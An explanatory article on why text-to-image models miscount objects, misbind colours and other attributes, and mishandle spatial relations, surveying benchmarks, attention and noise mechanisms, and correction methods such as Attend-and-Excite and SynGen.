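# Why image generators miss counts, attributes and spatial relations, and what that shows about following specifications

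## How a written request becomes a picture

A text-to-image model is a computer system that produces a picture from a written request, called a prompt. The best of these systems now make pictures that pass for photographs or professional artwork, but the pictures often don't match the prompt. A picture may show five objects when the prompt asked for four, put red on the wrong object, or swap left and right.

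Take the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". It makes seven demands that a viewer can check one at a time:

- the picture contains bicycles (object)
- there are four of them (count)
- they are white (attribute)
- the picture contains cows (object)
- there are three of them (count)
- they are plastic (attribute)
- the bicycles stand in front of the cows (relation)

Each of these is an atom, a demand in an image prompt that can be checked separately. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) introduced the term and the way of counting in *GenEval 2*, a set of 800 test prompts whose vocabulary includes every word of the bicycle example. "Three pink pigs" has three atoms, and the words "a" and "and" add no atoms. *GenEval 2* combines objects, attributes and relations mostly at random, producing requests such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Few photographs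 can show such a scene, so a model has to assemble it from parts.

Specification adherence means satisfying every stated demand of a request, whatever the general quality of the output. A picture must get all seven atoms right to pass, so one with five bicycles fails however beautiful it is. Faithfulness is the corresponding property of a model. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026) defines it as the probability that a model's picture satisfies everything in a given prompt. It is a probability because the same prompt gives a different picture each time. A model with a faithfulness of 0.3 on the bicycle prompt would get it wholly right about three times in ten.

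### From words to pixels

The first component is a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers, roughly one for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's Imagen, which took its encoder from T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. Enlarging this encoder improved the pictures' realism and their match to the prompt more than enlarging the network that generates the image did, so encoding the prompt was a good part of the difficulty, at least in 2022. Many other systems use the encoder from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP accepts only 77 tokens, so it doesn't process the rest of a longer prompt.

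The second component, the generator, makes the picture. Imagen's is a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise. Training takes a picture x with its caption c, mixes in random noise ε to give z = αx + σε, and has the network estimate the original from z and c. The penalty is the squared difference between estimate and original,

‖x̂(αx + σε, c) − x‖²,

averaged over a great many pictures and noise levels. To make a new picture the process starts from pure noise. The network estimates the clean picture, a sampling rule removes a little of the noise, and the cycle repeats until none remains. Imagen does this on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models then enlarge the result to 256 and finally 1,024 pixels a side. The number of bicycles is probably settled while the picture is still tiny.

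*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) describes two other families now in commercial use. Flow-matching models, such as FLUX.2 from Black Forest Labs, learn a velocity field that carries noise to picture along a straighter path, which can take fewer steps. Autoregressive models, such as Hunyuan Image 3.0, generate a picture by predicting discrete visual tokens one after another, much as a language model predicts words. Most current systems of any family work on a compressed "latent" version of the picture and convert it to pixels at the end. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces a general move from diffusion to flow matching, and towards unified models that both interpret and generate pictures. It describes its reading of the closed commercial systems as speculative.

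Words and picture meet in an operation called cross-attention. Each region i of the unfinished picture produces a query vector qᵢ, and each word j of the prompt supplies a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The weight that region i places on word j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors and the sum runs over all the words. The region then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If all goes well, a patch that is turning into a wheel puts most of its weight on "bicycles" and some on "white", while a patch further back attends to "cows" and "plastic". Every patch does this simultaneously, and again at each denoising step. Saharia and colleagues found that attending to the whole sequence of embeddings worked much better than pooling them into a single vector, as one would expect, since pooling blurs which word went with which. Many newer designs put words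 and image patches into one sequence and let everything attend to everything, but the arithmetic is the same.

The weights are continuous values. The formula does not require the weights on "white" and "bicycles" to fall in the same parts of the picture, or count how many separate patches have become bicycles.

A further setting controls how strongly the prompt steers the result. During training, Imagen's developers blanked out the caption 10% of the time, so that the same network also learned to remove noise with no prompt at all. At generation it makes both noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and combines them:

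ε̃(z, c) = w·ε(z, c) + (1 − w)·ε(z).

When the guidance weight w is 1, the estimate made without the prompt cancels out and guidance is off. When w is above 1, the combined estimate goes past the one made with the prompt, further in the direction the prompt had shifted it. That shift comes from the whole prompt, so a user can't raise w to emphasize "four" in particular.

Many systems first have a language model rewrite the prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Image generation*, says that the company's main language model automatically revises each prompt when it calls the image tool. Kamath and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o expand their prompts to as many as 110 words. One example they gave it to imitate turns "a photo of two backpacks" into a description of a black backpack and a navy one, side by side on a wooden floor. The rewrite replaces the number two with two separately described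 items, but it also adds colors and a floor that the user never requested, so Kamath and colleagues still compare the finished picture with the original prompt.

### Looking right and being right

An image generator can be good at realism but worse at following the caption, or the other way around. In one of Imagen's tests, raters compared a generated picture with the real photograph for the same caption and chose the generated one as more photorealistic about 40% of the time, where 50% would mean the two looked equally real. When raters judged whether the caption accurately described the picture, Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 and the real photographs 91.9. So on everyday captions, which seldom demand an exact count or an odd arrangement, the 2022 model's pictures matched the text about as well as photographs did but looked noticeably less real. The usual complaint today is that generated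 pictures look real but don't follow the text.

Changing the guidance weight, w, in a single model shows that realism and adherence to the prompt are separate qualities. Saharia and colleagues confirmed earlier reports that raising w brings the picture closer to the prompt but damages its appearance, with oversaturated colours and unnatural detail. They traced the damage to pixel values outside the range of the training pictures. Rescaling those values at every step improved both realism and adherence, so improving one doesn't have to worsen the other. Still, progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other.

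A system that can draw a convincing bicycle can still have trouble drawing four, partly because the training penalty measures error over the whole picture and has no term for number. An extra bicycle adds to the penalty only through its pixels, so a small one may well add less than a badly lit background does. Abdoli and colleagues argue more generally that none of the three families of generator explicitly represents a discrete rule such as "exactly four objects", so every such rule has to emerge from a continuous mapping between text and pixels. Vatsa and colleagues make a similar argument about attention, which works on all regions in parallel and has no explicit mechanism for counting them.

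Both papers offer this as an explanation, but neither tests it directly. Even without an explicit rule, the requested number clearly influences the picture. When people checked the pictures for *GenEval 2*, the best models had about 70% of the counts right, with targets from two to seven, where blind guessing would get one in six. But the generator has no step that ensures it draws exactly four bicycles, whereas a short computer program can do this by drawing a bicycle inside a loop that runs four times. In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) had coding models write programs that draw the requested picture. These programs satisfied more of the hard demands than any dedicated image model did, though their pictures were less pleasing to look at.

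### From DrawBench to the systems of late 2026

Systematic tests of such requests began in 2022. Saharia and colleagues published DrawBench alongside their model Imagen. It has 200 prompts in 11 categories, including colours, counts, spatial relations, written text, rare words and misspellings. Some prompts came from Reddit and others from an early critique of OpenAI's DALL-E 2 by Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson. Raters saw eight pictures from each of two models and said which set looked better and, separately, which matched the prompt better. The same year, Jiahui Yu and colleagues at Google released PartiPrompts, a set of more than 1,600 prompts, with their autoregressive model Parti. It also relied on people to judge the pictures.

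GenEval followed in 2023, with 553 short prompts and automatic scoring. Its counting prompts went no higher than four and covered one kind of object at a time. Models outgrew it, and by late 2025 human judges found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got nearly all of its prompts right. Kamath and colleagues responded by increasing the number of atoms in each prompt, up to ten, and models began failing again.

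The products changed quickly in 2026. In April OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.0, with a thinking mode that can plan a layout before drawing, as eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* (2026) reported. The company scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. OpenAI released GPT-Image-2.5 on 8 September, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported that people were using the company's image models to make more than 3 billion pictures a week. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers a successor.

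OpenAI advertises the 2.5 model as better at following complex visual instructions and less prone to drift as the instructions get more specific. The launch page gives no measurements, but outside evidence partly supports the claim. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-Image-2.5, Google's Nano Banana Pro, ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and more than a dozen other systems on 801 prompts, and each GPT-Image release did better than the one before. Nano Banana Pro came first among the dedicated image models, but it met every hard demand in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. That figure doesn't show how well it handles everyday requests, because the prompts were designed to be very difficult. They include a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun, and 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The dice prompt requires arithmetic as well as following instructions, so this is a wider test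 than checking the atoms of the bicycle prompt.

### Pictures as a small model

A small model here means a simple system that researchers study because a more important one is hard to study directly, as biologists study fruit flies. The more important system is a language model given a long list of instructions, or an agent (a language model that acts through software tools) working for hours under a set of rules. When such a system misses one instruction out of twenty, the lapse can be hard to find and explain. The instruction may have been ambiguous or may have conflicted with another, and two experts might not agree that the output broke it.

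Image generation removes much of this trouble. The bicycle prompt is nine words long and its requirements can be counted. A researcher can change only "four" to "five" and compare the results. Checking an image takes no expertise, and people mostly agree. In a pilot study of 200 items for *GenEval 2*, three annotators gave unanimous verdicts 91% of the time. Some disagreement will always remain over borderline cases, such as whether a cream bicycle is white. Raters can also judge realism separately from adherence, which makes it easier than in prose to see when an output's polish conceals a missed requirement.

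The comparison with language models is an inference that isn't argued for in these studies of image generators. Saharia and colleagues call text-to-image synthesis a "test bed", but for research on generative methods. The inference could fail because two systems can make similar errors for different reasons, so a remedy that works on one may do nothing for the other. An image generator may encode "four" correctly and still be unable to draw four objects. That inability can't explain why a language model misses a word limit, though it may have a different difficulty carrying out the request. An agent can also check and correct its work, which an image generator working in a single pass cannot do.

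Similar failures therefore don't show that the causes are similar, and the causes determine whether findings about one kind of system apply to another. Why do image generators miss counts, attributes and relations? Does further training remove those failures or only make them harder to notice? And do language models and agents miss parts of their instructions for similar enough reasons that the same answers apply?

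## Counting: why the wrong number of objects appears

Image generators now usually draw the right number of objects when a prompt asks for two or three, but rarely when it asks for twenty.

In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025) measured the decline in 15 models, including Google's Imagen 3, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their benchmark asks for one to fifteen objects, in prompts such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style", and five graduate students judged the pictures. The models succeeded on roughly 60 to 80% of prompts for one to five objects and 10 to 30% for six to ten. For eleven to fifteen, nearly all were below 10%. Imagen 3 had the highest overall average, 43%. These figures overstate how often individual pictures were correct, because each model made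 four pictures per prompt and needed only one to be right. With a success rate of 70%, as few as 26% of the individual pictures may have been right.

*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a finer breakdown. People checked 80 pictures for each number up to five and 40 for each number from six to ten. The table shows the percentage of pictures with exactly the requested number of objects.

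| Number requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 71 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 65 | 13 |
| FLUX.1 pro | 88 | 95 | 83 | 76 | 58 | 58 | 38 | 20 | 53 | 5 |

Both models did better on nine than on eight, perhaps because nine objects fit a three-by-three grid.

Image generators have become much better at producing small counts. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists scores on the counting part of GenEval, which tests counts only up to four: 39% for the older open model SDXL, 72% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 89% for Alibaba's Qwen-Image and 94% for the best modified version of Qwen-Image.

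*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for up to 100 objects. A perfect count scores 1, and the score falls in proportion to the error. For 76 to 100 objects, none of the five commercial systems plotted scored above 0.16, so their counts were far off. These scores are rough because people often disagree about how many objects such crowded pictures contain. The OpenAI pictures are also old, dating from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3.

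### Where the number gets lost

The text encoder must first capture the number in the prompt. CLIP can often match a picture with its caption from the kinds of object alone, without using how many there are. *Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) compares two Imagen models, one trained with an ordinary CLIP encoder and the other with a CLIP that had extra training on counting. The second was 1.5 to 2 times as reliable at drawing the requested number.

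A better encoder doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues point out that DALL-E 3, like Imagen, uses a language model as its encoder and still miscounts. The picture can also show the wrong number even when the encoding contains the right one. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) examined one of the encodings that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium receives. A simple linear formula could use that encoding to put large numbers in the right order 89% of the time, compared with 98% for small ones. But when people counted the objects in the model's pictures, only 4% of requests for 12 to 30 objects had produced exactly the right number.

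The generator also has to learn what each number looks like, but captions often omit the number. Someone who photographs a flock will probably write "sheep", not "twenty-three sheep". Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, found that Stable Diffusion 3 is more accurate on the numbers that appear more often in LAION-2B, a huge public collection of captioned pictures. This correlation doesn't show that frequency improves accuracy, because small numbers are both more common and easier to draw.

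Zhao and colleagues tried supplying the missing data. They made as many as 500,000 pictures with known counts from 1 to 50 by pasting drawings of objects onto grey backgrounds, then trained three existing models further on them. The models produced the exact count less than 23% of the time, and using more than 5,000 pictures brought no consistent gain. They conclude that the diffusion architecture itself is the bottleneck, but the experiment doesn't establish this because they trained only a small set of add-on weights for 10,000 steps. A model that saw exact counts throughout its original training might do better.

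### What the starting noise does

The starting noise fixes much of a picture's layout in the first denoising steps. Zhao and colleagues suspected that it also determines the count. They tested one of their further-trained models, based on FLUX.1-dev, by combining each of 100 noise samples with 3,000 prompts. Each sample placed objects in much the same positions whatever the prompt, and shifted the count towards a number typical of that sample, even when the prompts specified anything from 30 to 50 objects.

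Yue and Vance ran a related test on five open models without any further training, and their results complicate this account. They kept the noise fixed, changed only the number in the prompt, and checked whether the larger request produced more objects. A model in which the number word had no consistent effect would pass half the time, leaving out ties. For requests between two and eight, the models passed 80 to 99% of the time. Between 12 and 25 they separated:

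- FLUX.1-dev passed 47% of the time and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium 57%, so the number word gave little or no direction.
- SDXL was in between, at 65%.
- FLUX.2 klein passed 73% of the time and Qwen-Image 78%. That is about what one would expect from an estimator that aims for the requested number but often misses by a third or more.

These figures are based on 16 kinds of object per model, so the exact ranking is uncertain. The test is still more informative than exact accuracy, which is low whether a model tracks large numbers loosely or not at all.

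In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the noise fixes the layout of a large crowd but not its size. When Yue and Vance redrew only the fine-grained part of the noise and kept the coarse part, the image kept its composition, but the count changed about two-thirds as much as when they changed the number in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues were therefore right that the noise determines where the objects go but, at least for this model, wrong that a given noise sample comes with a fixed number of them.

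The number word also takes effect early enough to change the count. Yue and Vance swapped in a different number for five or six denoising steps at a time. Swapping in a small number moved the count in the right direction, but only during the first steps. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, swapping a large number into those steps changed the count in 64% of cases, but only 46% of the changes were in the right direction.

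### Merged and extra objects

Objects can also run together as they take shape. Wadhwa and colleagues model this by dividing the canvas into M regions, each with room for one recognisable object. If n objects land in regions at random, the chance that all of them stay separate is

P = (1 − 1/M)(1 − 2/M) … (1 − (n − 1)/M).

The same formula gives the chance that no two people in a room share a birthday. While n is small compared with M, the expected number of lost objects is about n(n − 1)/2M, so doubling the number requested roughly quadruples the loss. With 100 regions, four objects all stay separate 94% of the time, ten objects 63% and twenty objects 13%. Coordination reduces the loss. If each object has a probability λ of going to an unused region and otherwise lands at random, the expected loss is multiplied by about 1 − λ.

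This fits the steep decline, and it also fits their finding that, among prompts that specified a layout, those asking for a grid scored best. But they don't claim to have shown that merging is the cause, and the model can't explain pictures with too many objects. The experiment with fine-grained noise suggests a partial explanation for these extra objects. If details finer than the layout affect the count, the same crowded patch could end up as three desks or four.

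### Rewording the prompt and supplying a layout

Guo and colleagues tried rewording the request in four ways, and each lowered the 15 models' average score on this part of the test. The original wording averaged 42%. Splitting the number into a product, as in "3 times 4 watermelons", gave 26%, splitting it into a sum gave 23%, asking for a grid gave 34%, and specifying positions gave 20%. Few captions can have contained phrases like "3 times 4 watermelons", so the test doesn't rule out every rewording. Qwen-Image's own prompt rewriter, for example, raises the model's GenEval counting score from 89% to 93%. For large numbers, Yue and Vance also tried digits and a sentence giving the rows and columns of a grid, but no wording they tried got more than 7% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures exactly right.

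Intervening while the picture forms works better. *Make It Count* (2024) introduced CountGen, which tracks the separate objects emerging inside SDXL and corrects the layout when there are too many or too few. By human count, the share of correct pictures rose from 26 to 54% on one set of prompts, where DALL-E 3 reached 38%. Raters saw little loss of quality, with most raters preferring plain SDXL in only 23 of 200 comparisons. *Detection-Driven Object Count Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method that uses a detector to estimate the number of objects at each step and adjusts the encoded prompt accordingly. CountGen does much worse with large counts, however, scoring 0.69 on *NumBench* for up to 25 objects of one kind and 0.13 for 76 to 100.

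The largest gains come from encoding the requested number of objects in the starting noise. Zhao and colleagues marked out one box per requested object and weakened the noise inside each box to a tenth of its strength. After training with such noise, the model's exact-count accuracy on their synthetic pictures rose from 20% to 85% overall, and from 4% to 75% for more than 30 objects. On more natural scenes with two to six objects, the gain was smaller, from 75% to 85–86%, depending on how they marked the boxes.

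Yue and Vance got a similar result without further training. They arranged cut-outs of the object in a grid, covered the grid with noise and let Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium finish the picture. People found the requested number of objects in 59% of these pictures, compared with 4% when the model had only the prompt. When the grid and the prompt had different numbers, the three models they tried drew the prompt's number at most 3.5% of the time and kept the grid's number in at least half of the pictures, after allowing for chance.

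So these models can draw twenty objects if something else determines their positions. The method lowers image quality somewhat, and the program that lays out the grid does the counting instead of the generator.

### Miscounts in the systems of 2026

Counting was still among the hardest abilities in *DynEval* (Marjit, Baiju and colleagues, 2026), a broad evaluation of 36 models on 1,000 prompts. Performance fell quickly as prompts added objects and attributes, and even the strongest group of models had trouble with prompts that required counting several objects. The scores came from a judge model trained without human ratings and combine prompt adherence with image quality, so they are better for comparing abilities than for estimating how often a count is right. Judge models also miscount. The one audited in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) accepted the human count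 and no other for only 90% of 1,140 pictures.

Abdoli and colleagues tested four production systems on 48 very demanding prompts taken from descriptions of real photographs. Google's Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2 led with 84.8 and 82.3 points out of 100, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan Image 3.0 scored in the mid-60s. Miscounts were the two leaders' most common failure, with nine for Nano Banana Pro and eight for FLUX.2, roughly a third of all the requirements each missed.

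Abdoli and colleagues conclude that the leading models lose points mainly to miscounts and geometric artifacts, such as fused parts or extra limbs, but garbled lettering was more common than either in their own tallies. Some miscounts involved small numbers. When prompted for four boys on starting blocks at a swimming pool, Hunyuan drew three. A model that reliably draws four apples may still fail to draw four swimmers in a busy scene.

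This study is weak evidence for ranking the systems. It is small, comes from the data company Perle and uses one picture per prompt from each system. No person checked the verdicts of the judge, a Gemini model, which ranked a Gemini product first.

### Can a continuous generator count?

Guo and colleagues use the phrase "cannot count" in their title. Zhao and colleagues attribute wrong counts to the architecture, and Abdoli and colleagues similarly attribute them to the continuous mapping from text to pixels.

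Continuous generators can learn to draw small numbers of objects correctly. Qwen-Image, which is one, gets about nine in ten of GenEval's counts right. Jeong and colleagues trained small diffusion models from scratch, and the models largely learned to draw one to ten spheres once they had 100,000 examples. Continuity doesn't rule this out mathematically, because "three" and "four" are separate inputs with a gap between them, and a continuous function can map them to entirely different pictures.

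But a model can learn what three and four look like without learning to count. A child who can count to ten gets to eleven by repeating the same step, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the generators do anything similar. Yue and Vance further trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on 1,653 of its own pictures, each labelled with the true number of objects, from 12 to 30. The model learned counts up to about twelve, the most common number in the training set. Above that, human counts showed that asking for more objects still didn't reliably produce more.

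When the model was retrained with shuffled labels, it drew 33 to 36 objects for every request from 12 to 25. It could draw large groups of objects but had not learned which number word matches which group size. More training data might teach it this for higher numbers. Qwen-Image already gets 21% of requests for 12 to 30 objects exactly right, five times the rate of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

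## Attribute binding: why properties land on the wrong object

Attribute binding means giving each colour, material or other property to the object the prompt assigns it to. Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, give the example "a red book and a yellow vase". An image generator can get these colours wrong in three ways:

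- Omission: a requested property is missing, as when the vase comes out white.
- Swap: two properties trade places, giving a yellow book and a red vase.
- Leakage: a property spreads to something else, such as a vase as red as the book, or a yellow tablecloth.

One picture can combine these errors. If the book and the vase are both red, red has leaked and yellow is missing. A picture with the colors swapped, however, contains everything the prompt mentions: a book, a vase, something red and something yellow. A system that registers only which words occur can't distinguish it from the correct picture.

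These errors were very common in early open models. In *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) had people check where each property ended up in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4. With simple prompts, such as "a frog and a brown apple", 59% of the properties appeared on the right object and 69% on a wrong one. Because these add up to 128%, at least 28% of the properties must have appeared on both, which is leakage. With harder prompts, which gave an object up to three properties, 48% appeared on the right object and 30% on a wrong one, so at least 22% appeared on no object at all.

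### Text encoders that ignore word order

Stable Diffusion 1.4 gets its text embeddings from CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions. For a batch of pictures and captions, CLIP computes a similarity Sⱼₖ between picture j and caption k. Leaving out a scaling constant, training lowers

−log [ exp(Sⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Sⱼₖ) ]

for every picture, and a matching quantity for every caption. The penalty is small when a picture is more similar to its own caption than to the others in the batch. Those are usually about something else entirely, a dog on a beach or a plate of pasta, so the words "book" and "vase" are enough to find the match. Only a caption like "a yellow book and a red vase" would force CLIP to learn which colour goes with which object, and a batch seldom contains one.

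Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) proposed this explanation in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. A bag of words is a collection of words without any order. They made 28,748 test cases from real photographs, each with a correct caption and a swapped one. One swap turns a crouched cat and an open door into an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP chose the correct caption 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Two other models that match pictures with text, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88% and 87%, so the weakness isn't universal. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also scrambled the captions in two standard matching tests, and most models' scores fell only slightly, so a model can do well at the task CLIP trains on while ignoring word order.

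Further training with altered captions as wrong answers raised CLIP's score from 62% to 71%. It also raised CLIP's score at picking a real caption over four scrambled versions from 46% to 86%. The second gain may be larger because a model can reject many scrambled captions just for being badly formed, whereas "the open cat" is still grammatical.

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) tested text encoders without images by training a language model to reconstruct each caption from the single vector the encoder compresses it into. If a decoder trained for this task can't recover a detail, an image model probably can't use it either. With the larger of two CLIP encoders, the decoder exactly reproduced 82% of prompts like "an orange cat" but only 24% of prompts like "an orange cat and a brown dog". An encoder trained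 specifically for reconstruction averaged 93% across the prompt types, which shows that a single vector can hold this much information.

Exact reconstruction is a harsh test. The decoder tended to add details, so it reproduced even prompts as short as "a cat" exactly only 33% of the time. The result also applies more directly to DALL-E 2, which uses a single vector, than to Stable Diffusion, which receives an embedding for every token.

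Later work revised the idea that CLIP discards the pairing. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) trained linear classifiers to read the colour or other property of a named object from CLIP's embedding of a two-object caption. The classifiers were right at least 99% of the time, even on pairings they had not seen. But CLIP scored only between 50 and 56% when it had to choose between the correct caption and one with the properties swapped for pictures from the same datasets. So the text embedding contains the pairing, but CLIP doesn't use it when matching captions to pictures. The 99% is less striking than it looks, though, because classifiers reached 85% even with an encoder deliberately trained to ignore pairings.

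An image generator may also receive the pairing in a form it can't use well. Zarei and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 1.4's generator unchanged and adjusted only the text embedding, separately for each prompt, until it fitted a set of good pictures of that scene. They scored the results with a visual question answering (VQA) model, and the score for colours rose from 0.36 to 0.75, so the generator could draw many of these pairings when it had better input. This doesn't prove that CLIP caused the errors, since an embedding adjusted on pictures of a scene may carry more information than the words do. But a single linear layer, trained once and applied to every prompt, also improved binding.

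### What language-model encoders changed

Newer generators take their embeddings wholly or partly from language models. Yuksekgonul and colleagues guessed in 2022 that this was why Imagen, which uses T5, did better on such prompts. Zarei and colleagues later found that when CLIP processes "a green bench and a red car", the word "car" draws heavily on "green", while in T5 it draws more on "red". T5 also made fewer of these wrong connections than CLIP across 1,362 prompts about colour and texture.

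*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) had people grade pictures from five open models, with up to 30 prompts for each kind of failure. The table shows the percentage of pictures with correct binding.

| Property | SDXL | SD 3 Medium | SD 3.5 Medium | SD 3.5 Large | FLUX dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 40 | 97 | 93 | 97 | 93 |
| Shape | 3 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Texture | 23 | 37 | 53 | 63 | 43 |

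SDXL uses only CLIP encoders, while the newer models also use T5. On these prompts, wrong colours went from frequent in SDXL to rare in the newer models. We can't attribute all of this improvement to T5, because the newer models also have a different architecture, and developers now often train on detailed captions written by other models. Shape and texture improved too but remain unreliable. Part of the gap between them and colour may come from the prompts, which include unusual combinations such as a marble boat on a sea made of sandpaper.

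T5 doesn't seem to do the binding by itself. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) kept the embedding of one item from a prompt, replaced the rest with blanks, and looked at what FLUX schnell drew. Given only the embedding of "dog" from the prompt "a green dog", it drew a dog with no green in it. Across 15,950 pairs of items, the embedding of one item made the other appear in the picture only 11% of the time. This separation should prevent some mix-ups, but the generator presumably still has to put the green on the dog.

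### Colour words that act on both objects

Cross-attention lets a region of the vase draw on "red" as well as "yellow". If a region puts a weight of 0.4 on "vase", 0.3 on "yellow" and 0.2 on "red", it receives information from all three words, and the vase may come out orange, or yellow with a red rim. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) attributes leakage to this mixing.

*DifFRACT* (2026) traced leakage to particular features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept such as "red") inside a generator. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", a few red features contributed weakly to a blue feature in the picture. Strongly amplifying those red features turned the cup red with three of five noise samples. With the other two, the red features did not contribute to the blue feature, and amplifying them coloured the background instead. This would help explain why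 a prompt produces leakage on one attempt and not on the next, but the experiment used only one prompt and an artificially strong intervention.

Ordinary training does little to remove leakage. *Draw and Tell* (2026) points out that a penalty on pixels allows a hedged picture in which one object takes on the other's colour, whereas a description has to assign each colour word to one noun. The paper therefore trained diffusion models to describe what they draw and compared them with control models. Where only one of the two models got the prompt right, leakage accounted for 13 of the control's failures on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 6 of the describing model's. On FLUX.2 klein the counts were 17 and 8. Recent models therefore still leak, although these counts don't show how often.

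### Attend-and-Excite: correcting the picture as it forms

The attention weights are available while the picture forms, so a program can use them to detect a problem and intervene. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, did this with Stable Diffusion. Their method leaves the network alone and changes the unfinished picture, the latent z. For "a red book and a yellow vase", one step goes as follows:

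1. Run the network on z and average its attention weights over a grid of 16 by 16 regions. Ignore the marker that CLIP puts at the start of every prompt, which otherwise takes much of the attention, and rescale the remaining weights.
2. For each noun s, here "book" and "vase", smooth its map Aˢ so that a single stray region can't pass for an object. Then find the highest value in the map.
3. Compute the loss L = maxₛ (1 − max Aˢ), which depends only on the most neglected noun.
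4. Update the latent to z′ = z − α∇L, where α is the step size.
5. Carry out the normal denoising step from z′ instead of z.

Suppose the highest weight is 0.7 for "book" and 0.1 for "vase". The losses are 0.3 and 0.9, so L is 0.9 and the update targets only "vase". The gradient ∇L is the direction of change in z that increases L fastest, so moving z slightly the opposite way raises the highest weight on "vase", perhaps to 0.15. If "book" becomes the neglected noun at a later step, the update will raise its weight instead.

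One small update per step may not be enough to make a missing object appear, so at three points the method repeats the update until every noun's highest weight reaches at least 0.05 at the start, 0.5 at step 10 and 0.8 at step 20. Requiring 0.8 immediately would take many updates in a row, which can push z away from anything the network was trained on and produce an incoherent picture. The corrections stop after 25 of the 50 steps, because later steps no longer move the objects.

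Chefer and colleagues asked 65 people which of four methods produced images that best matched each prompt. For prompts with two coloured objects, 77% of responses favoured Attend-and-Excite and 6% favoured plain Stable Diffusion, though this part of the study used only ten prompts. Attend-and-Excite's loss has no term for colour, but Chefer and colleagues expected it to improve colours because CLIP's embedding of a noun already contains some of the meaning of the adjective before it.

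### Using grammar to pair the words

Rassin and colleagues developed SynGen, which works on the pairing directly. A parser (a program that analyses grammar) first finds that "red" belongs to "book" and "yellow" to "vase". SynGen then rescales each word's attention map to add up to 1 and measures the distance between two maps A and B as

dist(A, B) = ½ Σ A log(A/B) + ½ Σ B log(B/A),

summed over all regions. The distance is zero when the maps are identical and grows as they separate. Leaving out "a" and "and", the loss for the example prompt works out to

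L = dist(red, book) + dist(yellow, vase) − ½ [dist(red, yellow) + dist(red, vase) + dist(book, yellow) + dist(book, vase)].

Lowering the first two terms moves each colour word onto its noun. The bracket has a minus sign, so lowering L also moves the words for the book away from the words for the vase. The Attend-and-Excite loss depends on the best region for each noun, so it can be low even when "red" still covers much of the vase.

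People's checks of the pictures for the simple prompts show the difference. A property can count in both of the first two columns.

| Method | Properties on the right object | Properties on a wrong object | Objects missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 59% | 69% | 21% |
| Attend-and-Excite | 82% | 64% | 1% |
| SynGen | 95% | 24% | 3% |

Attend-and-Excite almost eliminated missing objects, which also restored many missing colours, but it hardly reduced the number of colours on the wrong objects. SynGen cut that number by about two-thirds. Its advantage was smaller on more natural captions, where it put 64% of the properties on the right object, compared with 53% for plain Stable Diffusion.

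SynGen takes about 10 seconds per picture instead of 4, and too much correction blurs the picture. Rassin and colleagues tried intervening for different numbers of steps. With too few, colours stayed on the wrong objects, and with all 50, more pictures came out blurred, so they settled on the first 25. Larger updates separated the objects better up to a point, then caused blurring.

Zarei and colleagues found a similar trade-off with their linear layer. They used it only for roughly the first fifth of denoising, when the composition forms, and kept most of its benefit with little loss of image quality.

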